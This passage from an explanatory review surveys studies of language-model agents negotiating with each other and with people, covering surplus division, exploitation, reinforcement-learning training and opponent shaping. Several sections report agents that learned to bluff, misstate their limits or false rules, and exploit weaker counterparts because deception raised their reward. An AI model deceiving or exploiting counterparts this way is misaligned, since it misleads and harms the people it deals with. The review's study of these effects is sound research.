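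A hard-bargaining seller might also deliberately offer the wrong quantity. Suppose it makes a final offer of two contracts, one meant for each kind of buyer. It could offer 40 units for $2,160, which is everything a low-demand buyer expects to earn from them. But a high-demand buyer could take that contract, resell all 40 units for $2,400 and keep $240, so the seller has to leave that buyer at least $240 in profit on the larger order. If the seller cuts the small contract to 35 units for $1,981, the high-demand buyer could make only $119 from it.

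The seller then loses $29 when demand is low and gains $121 when demand is high. If the two are equally likely, the seller is $46 better off on average, and the joint gain is about $15 smaller. Nobody made a mistake and every negotiation ended in a deal. The joint gain fell because the seller shrank one buyer's order to get more out of the other.

The agents showed little sign of this kind of calculation. Sellers mostly opened near 60 units instead of offering separate contracts. High-demand buyers ordered 7.1% less than the best quantity, and a language model classified some of their reasoning as attempts to pass as low-demand buyers. But they did this least when they were impatient, which is when they should in theory do it most. The smaller orders alone don't show that they were hiding their demand.

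Many deals that leave one side worse off than no deal only transfer money to the other side. If the bicycle buyer agrees to pay $110, it loses $10, the seller gains $70, and the joint gain is still $60. The joint gain falls only if the terms also waste value, or if the item is worth less to the buyer than to the seller. The supply-chain results fit this. The 138 loss-making deals made up 6.4% of the negotiations but accounted for only 0.56 points of lost surplus, so the average one wasted about 9% of the available surplus.

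In 79% of these loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it expected to earn, despite instructions to reject such terms. Almost all of the deals involved baseline models, which accepted a loss-making deal 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for flagships. The rate was 36% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B. These were the only two of the nine models that don't reason in a separate stage before they answer, but they were also the oldest. A loss-making deal transfers surplus from one side to the other, but if the principal discovers the mistake and cancels the contract, the whole surplus is lost, as in an impasse.

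### What explains the size and the split

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that capability creates value and patience determines how it is divided. The researchers used a *Shapley decomposition* of the variance, adding four factors to a statistical model in every possible order and averaging how much of the variation each one explained.

| Factor | Variation in joint efficiency explained | Variation in buyer's share explained |
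|---|---|---|
| Model tier | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Patience | 0.5% | 13.8% |
| Buyer's demand | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Who proposes first | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four | 7.1% | 15.4% |

The four factors together explain only 7% of the variation in efficiency and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. The rest comes from other sources, including random variation between runs of the same model. Of the explained variation, model tier accounts for 66% in efficiency and patience for 90% in the buyer's share.

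The analysis also leaves out impasses and loss-making deals, where weak models did worst, so it probably understates how much capability affects the total. Patience may look so important for the split partly because the researchers varied it so widely. It would have explained less if the discount factors had ranged only from 0.85 to 0.9.

These results come from models facing copies of themselves. To see what a capability gap does, the researchers ran 480 negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, with each model in both roles. The buyer's share depended heavily on who was selling:

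| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model averaged a profit of $931 when selling to the weaker one, while the weaker model averaged $680 when selling to the stronger one. Before discounting, the joint gain was no smaller in mismatched pairs than in matched pairs. Every mismatched negotiation ended in a deal, and mismatched pairs captured 96.8% of the maximum surplus, compared with 96.1% for matched pairs, a difference that could easily be chance.

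Hard bargaining reduced the joint gain by delaying agreement. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out for 2.46 rounds on average, against 2.03 for GPT-5-mini. At a discount factor of 0.9, that delay reduces the value to both sides by about 4%, which is small compared with the 17-point shift in how they split it.

The shares are mixed evidence of selective exploitation. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got only 2.7 points more from GPT-5-mini than from a copy of itself. As a buyer, it got 14.4 points more when the seller was GPT-5-mini than when the seller was GPT-5.2, but GPT-5-mini also got 6.7 points more as a buyer when it faced the weaker seller.

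The three companies' flagship models also negotiated with one another 1,440 times and always reached agreement. Gemini-3-Pro bargained hardest. Its opening offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, and as a buyer it got 67%. But as a high-demand buyer, it asked for close to the right quantity, 80 units, at only 4% to 6% above the seller's cost. That comes close to the harmless case of a seller who knows the buyer's limit, because the agent bargains hard over price while proposing sensible terms on everything that affects the total surplus. Gemini and GPT-5.2 together captured 98.7% of the maximum possible surplus.

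Joint losses were largest when Qwen3-Max was the seller. GPT-5.2 buyers took 66% of the surplus from it, and the pair captured 91.9% of the total. Gemini buyers were tougher and took 79%, but the pair captured more of the total, at 94.0%. When GPT-5.2 or Gemini sold to Qwen, the pair captured over 98%. In these pairings, joint loss depended more on having a poor seller than on having a tough counterpart.

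### Whether exploitation defeats itself

Exploitation can reduce the joint gain without leaving the exploiter worse off. When people argue that it is self-defeating because a greedy bargainer gets too few deals, they may therefore be right about the two sides together but wrong about the exploiter. The seller who asks for $50 fails to sell half the time and wastes a quarter of the joint gain, but no other price earns it more. Likewise, the tough bicycle seller came out ahead as long as it still closed about 63% of its sales.

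*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* shows that frequent rejection needn't reduce the total either. Its 216 human participants played in groups of three, each starting with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, each blue chip that passed from the first to the second created $0.70. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine proposals in all, and kept their gains as real money.

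The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' values and propose whichever swap has the highest expected gain for themselves. The results for the version with three colours were:

| Players | Share of best joint gain | Proposer's average gain from accepted swaps | Proposer's average gain from rejected swaps, had they gone ahead |
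|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 |

The Bayesian agents made the most selfish proposals, and the other players often rejected them, but their groups gained the most. One reason is that a proposer looking for a large gain has to find chips that someone else values very differently, and moving those chips also creates the most value for the group. Soft bargaining can also cause a joint loss. GPT-4o's accepted swaps were generous, offering almost 1.8 chips for each one requested, but many created little value. Agents also agreed to early swaps that used up the chips they needed for better swaps later.

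These results don't show that exploitation is harmless, because each group contained only one kind of player and no strong agent ever faced a weak one. The Bayesian agents were also programmed to accept any swap that left them better off, however lopsided, so a greedy proposal failed only if it would have made the others worse off or if the others didn't have the chips. When a proposal failed, the proposer lost one turn and learned something about the others' values. People may refuse an unfair offer even when accepting it would leave them better off, and in a one-off sale the proposer has no next turn. The same greedy proposals might have created much less value in a mixed group.

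The LLM players were also 2024 models. The researchers tried two smaller, newer models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini, which did worse than GPT-4o. About 90% of these two models' proposals traded a single chip for a single chip, so they rarely lost anything but created little value.

A tournament can test whether selfish agents do better against varied opponents. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had agents divide a set of items that the two sides valued differently. The pool contained nine LLM variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple hand-written strategies. The researchers then treated the choice of agent as a *meta-game* in which each principal picks an agent to send. At an equilibrium, neither principal could do better by switching agents.

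This lets researchers compare how well an agent does for its principal with how good its deals are for both sides. An agent's *regret* is how much its principal could gain by sending a different agent. *Welfare* is the combined value of what the two sides receive, and a division is *envy-free* if neither side would rather have the other's items. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit, which suggests that an agent can have low regret without being selfish.

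A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, so a principal choosing an agent has to consider how it handles a stubborn counterpart as well as how well it cooperates. More detailed strategic advice in the prompt reduced the models' obvious mistakes.

*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of two-player economic games played in ordinary language, found that no single model maximised both efficiency and fairness against every other model. The results depended on which two models were paired. This is a reason not to generalise from a few good performers, since an agent that creates a large joint gain with one counterpart may create a much smaller one with another.

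### Greedy agents in a group

Greed can do more damage when a deal needs several parties' consent. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which six GPT-4 agents negotiated over a project such as an airport. One agent led the project, another controlled its budget, and the other four represented groups that would benefit from it, oppose it or want restrictions on it. They had to settle five issues, which allowed 720 possible deals, but only about 55 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the leader and the budget holder. After 24 turns, the leader made a final proposal.

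The researchers told most agents to compromise and told one or two to maximise their own scores. They ran each version 20 times:

| Version | Negotiations that ended in an acceptable deal |
|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants restrictions | 57% |
| Two greedy parties that would benefit from the project | 65% |
| Greedy project leader | 27% |

With 20 runs, the drop from 81% to 57% could be chance, but the drop to 27% is too large to be chance. A greedy leader is especially harmful because it chooses the final terms, as the seller does in the final-offer example, and here at least four others must agree to them.

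Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the greedy agent could still benefit, since the final deal sometimes gave it too much at the expense of the others or of the leader. But its gains had to make up for many lost deals. An agent that got no deal received only its minimum acceptable score. To break even, a greedy leader would therefore have needed three times the usual surplus from each successful deal, and the greedy party that wanted restrictions would have needed about 1.4 times as much as usual.

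An agent told to sabotage the talks did no more damage than a greedy one. When the researchers instructed the party seeking restrictions to sabotage the deal, the others still reached one 58% to 63% of the time, though the test for success was slightly different. The saboteur's proposals were so plainly against the majority's interests that the other agents often united behind an alternative. A greedy agent was still trying to reach a deal, so its demands were more reasonable and harder to dismiss.

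Weaker agents also reduced the joint gain when no agent was greedy. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the project leader, with the same instructions to compromise, the success rate fell from 81% to 50%. When it replaced the parties that would benefit from the project, the rate fell to 62%. The principals with strong agents lost deals too.

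## How training on individual reward produces exploitation

The greedy agents in Abdelnabi and colleagues' experiment bargained hard because they were instructed to. An agent can also become greedy without such instructions if a developer trains it on the payoffs it earns.

### Learning from payoffs

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries things out, receives a number called a *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. For a negotiator, the training works roughly like this:

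1. The agent bargains with a practice partner until they agree or the talks fail.
2. It receives its own payoff as the reward, or zero after an impasse.
3. The training program compares this reward with the average of other recent attempts.
4. If the reward was above average, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make the offers and messages it sent more likely. If it was below average, the program makes them less likely.

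Suppose the agent and its partner are dividing a total of 1, and the partner accepts any demand up to 0.8. At first the agent demands 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often, which earns it 0.5, 0.8 and nothing, for an average of 0.43. Demands of 0.5 and 0.8 both earn more than the average, so training makes both more common. But as the agent demands 0.9 less often, the average rises above 0.5, and training starts to make demands of 0.5 rarer too. The agent ends up demanding 0.8 every time, without needing to model its partner as weak.

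The *objective*, the quantity that training tries to maximise, is here just the agent's average payoff:

maximise the average of u_own

A developer can also give the counterpart's payoff a weight, w:

maximise the average of u_own + w × u_other

An agent with w = 0 is purely selfish, while one with w = 1 values only the joint gain, regardless of how it is split.

### A yielding partner and a wary one

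An agent that has practised only with the yielding partner will also demand 0.8 from other people's agents. Suppose it meets a wary partner that accepts a demand of s with probability 1 − s. The agent's expected payoff is s × (1 − s), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent demands half, as with the seller's final offer to a buyer with a secret limit. The learned demand of 0.8 earns an average of 0.16. The wary partner refuses it four times out of five, so the joint gain averages 0.2, compared with 0.5 when the agent demands half.

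Adding some wary partners to the practice sessions may not help. If a fraction q of partners are wary and the agent can't tell which, a demand s of up to 0.8 earns s − qs² on average. The best demand stays at 0.8 until wary partners make up more than 62.5% of the sessions. If the agent can tell them apart, it will learn to ask yielding partners for 0.8 and wary ones for 0.5, which is selective exploitation.

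A weight on the partner's payoff doesn't always help either. With the yielding partner, any weight below 1 changes nothing, because each extra 0.1 the agent takes is worth more to it than the partner's loss of 0.1. The weight matters when the partner can refuse, since an impasse then costs the agent a share of the partner's payoff as well as its own. An agent trained with the wary partner would learn the following:

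| Weight on partner's payoff | Demand learned | Chance of a deal | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row has the largest joint gain, but few principals would want an agent that asks for nothing.

In a negotiation over several items, the weight also affects who gets what. With a weight of 0.25, an agent is willing to give up an item if its partner values it more than four times as much as the agent does. With a weight of 1, it gives up any item its partner values more.

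### Practising against a soft partner

One of the first experiments on training AI agents to negotiate in ordinary language produced something close to the yielding-partner example. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided some books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and got nothing if the two failed to agree. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these people, and it wrote fluently but compromised too readily.

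The researchers then trained the imitating model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its own score. It practiced against a fixed copy of the original imitating model, because when both sides kept learning, their language drifted away from English. In some tests the agent also planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation after each, and sending the message with the best average result.

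The table counts impasses as zero, and the totals are sums of the two sides' scores.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's score | Partner's score | Total | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitating model | 5.4 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 87.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | Imitating model | 7.1 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 89.9% |
| The same, with planning | Imitating model | 8.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 94.4% |
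| Imitation only | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | People | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% |
| The same, with planning | People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% |

Training raised the agent's score and slightly raised the two sides' combined score against the model that imitated people, but it lowered both sides' scores against actual people. With planning added, the agent outscored the people it faced, but only because their scores had fallen so much. Its own score was no better than the imitating model's.

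Lewis and colleagues attribute the failed deals to harder bargaining. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the imitating model than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. Of the deals that people accepted, 82% were Pareto efficient when the trained agents used planning, compared with 66% for the imitating model. The total per completed deal also rose from 13.8 points to 15.1, so anyone who looked only at completed deals would have concluded that training created value.

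The agents also learned to bluff. In one dialogue, only the hats were worth anything to the agent, but it first asked for the books as well. It then gave up the books as if this were a concession and finished with a perfect score. The researchers hadn't specifically rewarded deception, and they report that the people in the original dialogues were generally honest.

### Selfish and prosocial agents

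Training on individual reward doesn't always produce a lopsided deal, because the other side may be learning to resist. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of small neural networks from scratch to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries that each side valued differently. Some pairs were selfish, with each agent rewarded only for its own share, and others were prosocial, with both agents rewarded for their combined total. When selfish agents could exchange binding proposals, they learned to compromise, and each got more than half the value it would have got from taking every item.

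Selfish pairs did worse when they could send only strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding. They achieved 75% of the best joint gain, about the same as the 77% they achieved with no communication. Their messages were mostly one symbol repeated, and they asked for everything regardless of what the other side sent. Prosocial pairs learned to use the symbols to tell each other what they valued, and achieved 99%. An agent that will use whatever it learns against its partner gives the partner no reason to reveal anything, so both miss trades that would have helped them.

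The selfish agents also learned to exploit the deadline. When every negotiation had ten turns, the agent that moved first could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept or get nothing. Cao and colleagues prevented this by making the number of turns random.

Prosocial agents were easy to exploit. In another experiment, a selfish agent trained with a group of ten others, of which either one or five were prosocial. With one prosocial agent in the group and binding proposals, a selfish agent that moved first got 81% of its maximum payoff from that agent, or 96% when every agent had a name tag. A selfish agent that moved second got 76% without name tags and 95% with them.

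This is some of the clearest evidence that training can produce selective exploitation. The selfish agent took more from a prosocial counterpart when it could recognise which agent it was facing than when it could not. Its internal representations of the other agents also fell into two groups, selfish and prosocial, though nobody had labelled them. However, these were tiny networks that had played millions of practice games, and a language model that meets a stranger has no identifier to recognise it by.

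### Car salesmen and credulous buyers

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, May 2026) repeats this kind of training with a modern language model and also measures honesty. The agents haggled over ten groceries, such as rice, salt and bananas. For each negotiation, the researchers drew the seller's limit from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half, so a deal was always worth making. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. In every round, both agents submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's ask, they traded halfway between the two prices.

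The researchers varied whether both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other's limit. Each agent knew its own limit. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from.

They began with five untrained models, by which they mean models without any extra training in bargaining. Each negotiated with a copy of itself, 80 times in each condition, and at least 97.5% of the negotiations ended in a deal. Theory predicts that an informed agent facing an uninformed one will capture most of the surplus. The opposite happened with every model:

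| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the uninformed agent opens with an ambitious price and the informed agent concedes towards it. Not knowing the other side's limit may make it easier to open ambitiously. A rice seller who knows the buyer will pay at most $2.30 has little reason to ask for more, but one who knows only that the limit is below $3.00 may open at $2.90. The researchers didn't assign the opening offers, so the anchoring explanation remains untested.

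The result also complicates the TERMS-Bench finding that Opus 4.7 did much better once it knew its counterpart's true characteristics. The counterparts in TERMS-Bench conceded by formula. Here the informed agent faced a copy of itself that pushed back, so knowing a counterpart's limit seems to help an agent only if it can also resist pressure to concede.

The informed agents misled their counterparts on average and still ended up with the smaller share, so generosity doesn't explain the result. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 (lies outright about its limit) to 4 (helps the other side even to its own disadvantage), with 2 for an agent that withholds information but doesn't mislead. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, an Opus 4.7 seller that would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread claimed it couldn't go below $2.30,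 and got $2.30.

### What training changed

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it with its own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The model attempted each negotiation 16 times, and the training program ranked the attempts by payoff and made the better ones more likely. In some runs only the buyer learned, against an unchanged Qwen3-8B as the seller, and in others only the seller learned. Only the learning side knew both limits. The researchers tried two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they restrict the change made in each step.

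| Role trained | Algorithm | Surplus per deal shifted to the trained side | Change in its honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 45 points | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 46 points | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 35 points | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 47 points | −0.72 |

Training therefore taught the informed side to win the larger share it had previously failed to get. The agents also got better prices in the conditions where they weren't informed, so they had learned more than how to use their information.

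Training the sellers lowered the agreement rate by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. Every deal was worth making, so each lost sale was a joint loss. The untrained buyers lost the most. With CISPO, the average price of a completed deal was slightly above the buyer's limit, and the buyer's average share of the surplus fell from 63% to −3%. The untrained Qwen3-8B buyer was an extreme case of a yielding partner, because it accepted prices that it should have refused.

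In a third set of runs, one model learned both roles by bargaining against itself. After training, it pushed prices up as a seller two to three times as far as it pushed them down as a buyer. When it played both sides and only the buyer knew both limits, prices moved about 20 points towards the seller. The study doesn't establish why, but one possibility is that prices can't go below zero and have no upper limit, so a seller's opening offer can be much further outside the reasonable range than a buyer's.

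The trained pair also closed fewer deals. In the same condition, CISPO training reduced the joint gain from 90% of the maximum to 83%. The paper's main text gives a loss of up to 14 points for two trained agents, but according to its appendix, that loss came from trained sellers facing untrained buyers, and the figure for two trained agents was about 8 points. Either way, principals who both paid for this training would have had less to share than if neither had.

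In one published example, two copies of the model bargained over a large bag of salt. The buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before the joint training, they settled at $5.84. After it, the seller opened at $7.00 and they settled at $6.50, above the buyer's limit. The seller's opening message was almost equally bland both times and mentioned only a fair price, but GPT-5.2 rated the seller's honesty at 2 before training and 0 after it. GPT-5.2 could see the offers and both limits, so some of the fall in its ratings may reflect higher prices attached to the same polite wording. The bluffing that Lewis and colleagues observed is less ambiguous, because their agent misrepresented what it wanted.

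These results come from one small model, trained with its reasoning switched off and tested on one-off sales. A larger model trained on many kinds of counterpart might bargain more flexibly. But as in *Deal or No Deal?*, although the reward specified neither deception nor aggression, the agents learned both because these tactics increased it.

### Extortion in repeated games

When the same two parties meet repeatedly, an agent can exploit its counterpart through the way it responds to past behaviour. The standard model is the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two players each start a round with 1 point, and a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Each player ends the round with 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector ends with 4 points and the other with none.

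In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in such a game can fix the ratio between the two sides' gains, whatever the other player does. They called the lopsided versions *extortion*. One extortion strategy for this game has two rules:

- If the counterpart cooperated last round, cooperate with probability 60%.
- If the counterpart defected last round, defect.

Each time the counterpart cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points in the next round, a net gain of 0.8. The extortioner receives 3 points and gives up an average of 0.6 in return, a net gain of 2.4. Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner therefore gains three times as much as its counterpart over many rounds. The counterpart can refuse to cooperate, but then both sides get only 1 point a round.

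A counterpart that cares only about its own payoff does best against an extortioner by always cooperating. The extortioner then averages 3.4 points a round and the counterpart 1.8. Their total is 5.2, compared with 6 if both always cooperated, so the joint loss is small but the split is very uneven. An agent trained on its own payoff is especially easy to extort, because its training will lead it to keep cooperating despite that split.

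### Learning that accounts for the other learner

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the counterpart as a fixed part of the environment. But a counterpart may be learning too, and what it learns depends on how the agent behaves. *Opponent shaping* accounts for this in training, so the agent learns to influence what its counterpart learns.

The first well-known method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two sides' parameters, and V₁ the agent's expected payoff. The ordinary learner and the LOLA learner then have different objectives:

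ordinary: maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

LOLA: maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Δθ₂ is the change the counterpart is about to make to increase its own payoff. It depends on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour determines which actions give the counterpart a higher payoff. If the agent always defects, the counterpart learns to defect, but if the agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the counterpart learns to cooperate, which benefits the agent. Two LOLA agents trained together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to play *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move.

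*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes several drawbacks of LOLA. The method assumes that the agent knows how its counterpart learns, it accounts for only one learning step ahead, and its estimates are noisy. The computation it requires also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, proposed a much cheaper method and proved that earlier opponent-shaping methods do the same thing implicitly. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a term:

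adjusted advantage = own advantage now + b × (own past advantages) × (counterpart's advantage now)

Here b sets the strength of the effect, and the sum of past advantages gives more weight to recent rounds. Suppose b is 0.5, and the agent loses 1 by making a concession that gives the counterpart 3. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the adjusted advantage of conceding is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = +2, so the agent becomes more likely to concede. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −4, so the agent becomes less likely to concede.

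The method resembles weighting the counterpart's payoff, except that the weight changes with experience. It is positive when the agent has done well and negative when it has done badly. A fixed weight of 1 leaves an agent open to exploitation, whereas this agent stops being generous when a counterpart takes advantage of it. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to more than two agents by summing the extra term over all the others.

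### Shaping with language models

Opponent shaping can produce exploitation as easily as cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, both Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on repeated games in which each move was a single word or letter. One model, the ordinary learner, updated its parameters after every block of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five blocks, based on its total reward across them, so it could learn to give up points early to teach its opponent habits that would earn it more points later.

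In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. A shaper averaged 3.96, more than extortion could earn, while its opponent averaged 0.10. An extortioner has to leave its counterpart better off than under mutual defection, or the counterpart would have no reason to cooperate, but the shaper's opponent learned to keep cooperating even though it earned less. The combined score still rose from 2 to about 4, because one player cooperating creates more value than none, but the shaper gained 2.96 points while its opponent lost 0.90.

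The same method produced cooperation when the incentives were different. In the *stag hunt*, where both players do best by cooperating but each is safer alone, ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points and usually chose the safe option. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation required giving the shaper a bonus when both players cooperated. When its reward was instead the sum of both players' payoffs, this again produced an exploitable agent, and the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate and its opponent to defect.

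In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to try to produce agents that cooperate without being exploited. One of their games, Trust-and-Split, resembles a real negotiation. Two players divide ten coins in each round, and each holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Both then see the hands and claims, so they can detect a lie before the next round.

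The best joint strategy is to tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins, which gives each player an average of 50 per round. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when the researchers trained them on their own rewards. They often told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway.

The next table compares three kinds of agent, all based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They include greedy agents, which were trained on their own reward, and cooperators, which were trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

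| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Greedy | Cooperator | 50.6 | 17.5 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |

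When paired with a cooperator, a greedy agent earned only 0.7 more than a second cooperator would have, but the cooperator earned 32.4 less. The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy agents, and with one another they achieved 83% of the best possible total. They still exploited unconditional cooperators a little, taking somewhat more than half.

In a harder test, Piche and colleagues trained an ordinary selfish learner against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. It learned to cooperate because the agent retaliated against greed. When they trained the same kind of learner against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, it learned to exploit the larger model. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model went along. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. A small model that has practised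 against a particular larger one may therefore come out ahead despite being less capable.

The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced garbled text. The researchers also tested the method only in two-player games. Training requires access to the counterpart's rewards, although the finished agent needs no private information about its counterpart. A developer has these rewards when it trains an agent against copies of itself, as Piche and colleagues did, but not when the agent practises against a rival company's negotiator.

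## People as the weaker side

Agents will bargain with people as well as with other agents. A person can be the weaker party when haggling directly with an agent, as a shopper might with a store's chatbot, or when sending a weaker agent than the other side's. A person who bargains directly sees every offer and can refuse it, but someone represented by a weak agent may see nothing until the deal is done and, as Project Deal suggests, may not notice having done worse.

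### Business students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of an MBA negotiation course at an elite American university. In one exercise, Main Street, a student sold a small property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. In another, Top Talent, a recruiter and a candidate for a senior marketing job negotiated seven issues, including salary, start date, remote work and vacation.

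| Exercise | Sessions | Agreement rate | Students' share | GPT-5's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street | 89 | 92.1% | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Top Talent | 55 | 92.7% | 53.8% | 46.2% |

(The shares cover only completed deals, 68 in Main Street and 40 in Top Talent, which the researchers selected to balance conditions such as who spoke first.)

The property sellers got about 10 percentage points less than an even split, a gap too large to be chance. Part of that gap may come from the role, since the students were always the sellers. In Top Talent, the students' small lead could easily be chance. They had just been coached in this kind of multi-issue bargaining, and they did the exercise in their own time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that trained students don't reliably outperform the agent, but 40 deals are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

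The results don't show whether the two sides' combined gains fell. About seven of the 89 property sessions ended in an impasse. If we count those as zero, the students averaged roughly 37% of the available surplus and GPT-5 about 56%, and 8% went to nobody. But no pairs of students negotiated the same sale, so we don't know whether two people would have reached an impasse less often. Top Talent also lacks this comparison.

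Students did negotiate with one another in a third exercise, SnyderMed, about a short consulting job. Both sides can gain from trades in it because, for example, the candidate values a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary. The 23 student pairs achieved 87% of the best joint gain, while pairs of GPT-5 copies achieved 96%. GPT-5 can evidently find joint gains, so a student and GPT-5 might achieve a higher joint gain than two students would. Nobody has tested that pairing in this exercise.

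These students were also unusually well prepared. An ordinary person selling a property might lose more to GPT-5 than they did, or might refuse more often.

### Scoring the agents

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate against one another in Top Talent and two other exercises. In one, the two sides haggle over the price of clearing storm debris. In the other, an inventor licenses a health compound to a firm that is less confident that regulators will approve it. If the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the firm puts it at 20%, then by their own estimates a $10 million bonus payable on approval is worth $6 million to the inventor and costs the firm only $2 million. Both can therefore gain by moving money into the bonus.

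A chess-style rating counts wins and losses, which would treat a 51–49 split the same as a 90–10 split. The ranking model in *PieArena* uses the size of the difference instead:

expected difference in shares = tanh(η/2)

η = (skill of i − skill of j) + first-speaker effect + role effect

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. If the speaking order and roles give neither side an advantage, a skill gap of 0.4 predicts a difference of about 0.2, or a 60–40 split, which is close to what GPT-5 got from the property sellers. A gap of 0.8 predicts about 69–31. The model fits all the negotiations at once, so their order doesn't affect the ranking. But the scores depend only on shares, so a high-ranked agent might still cause large joint losses.

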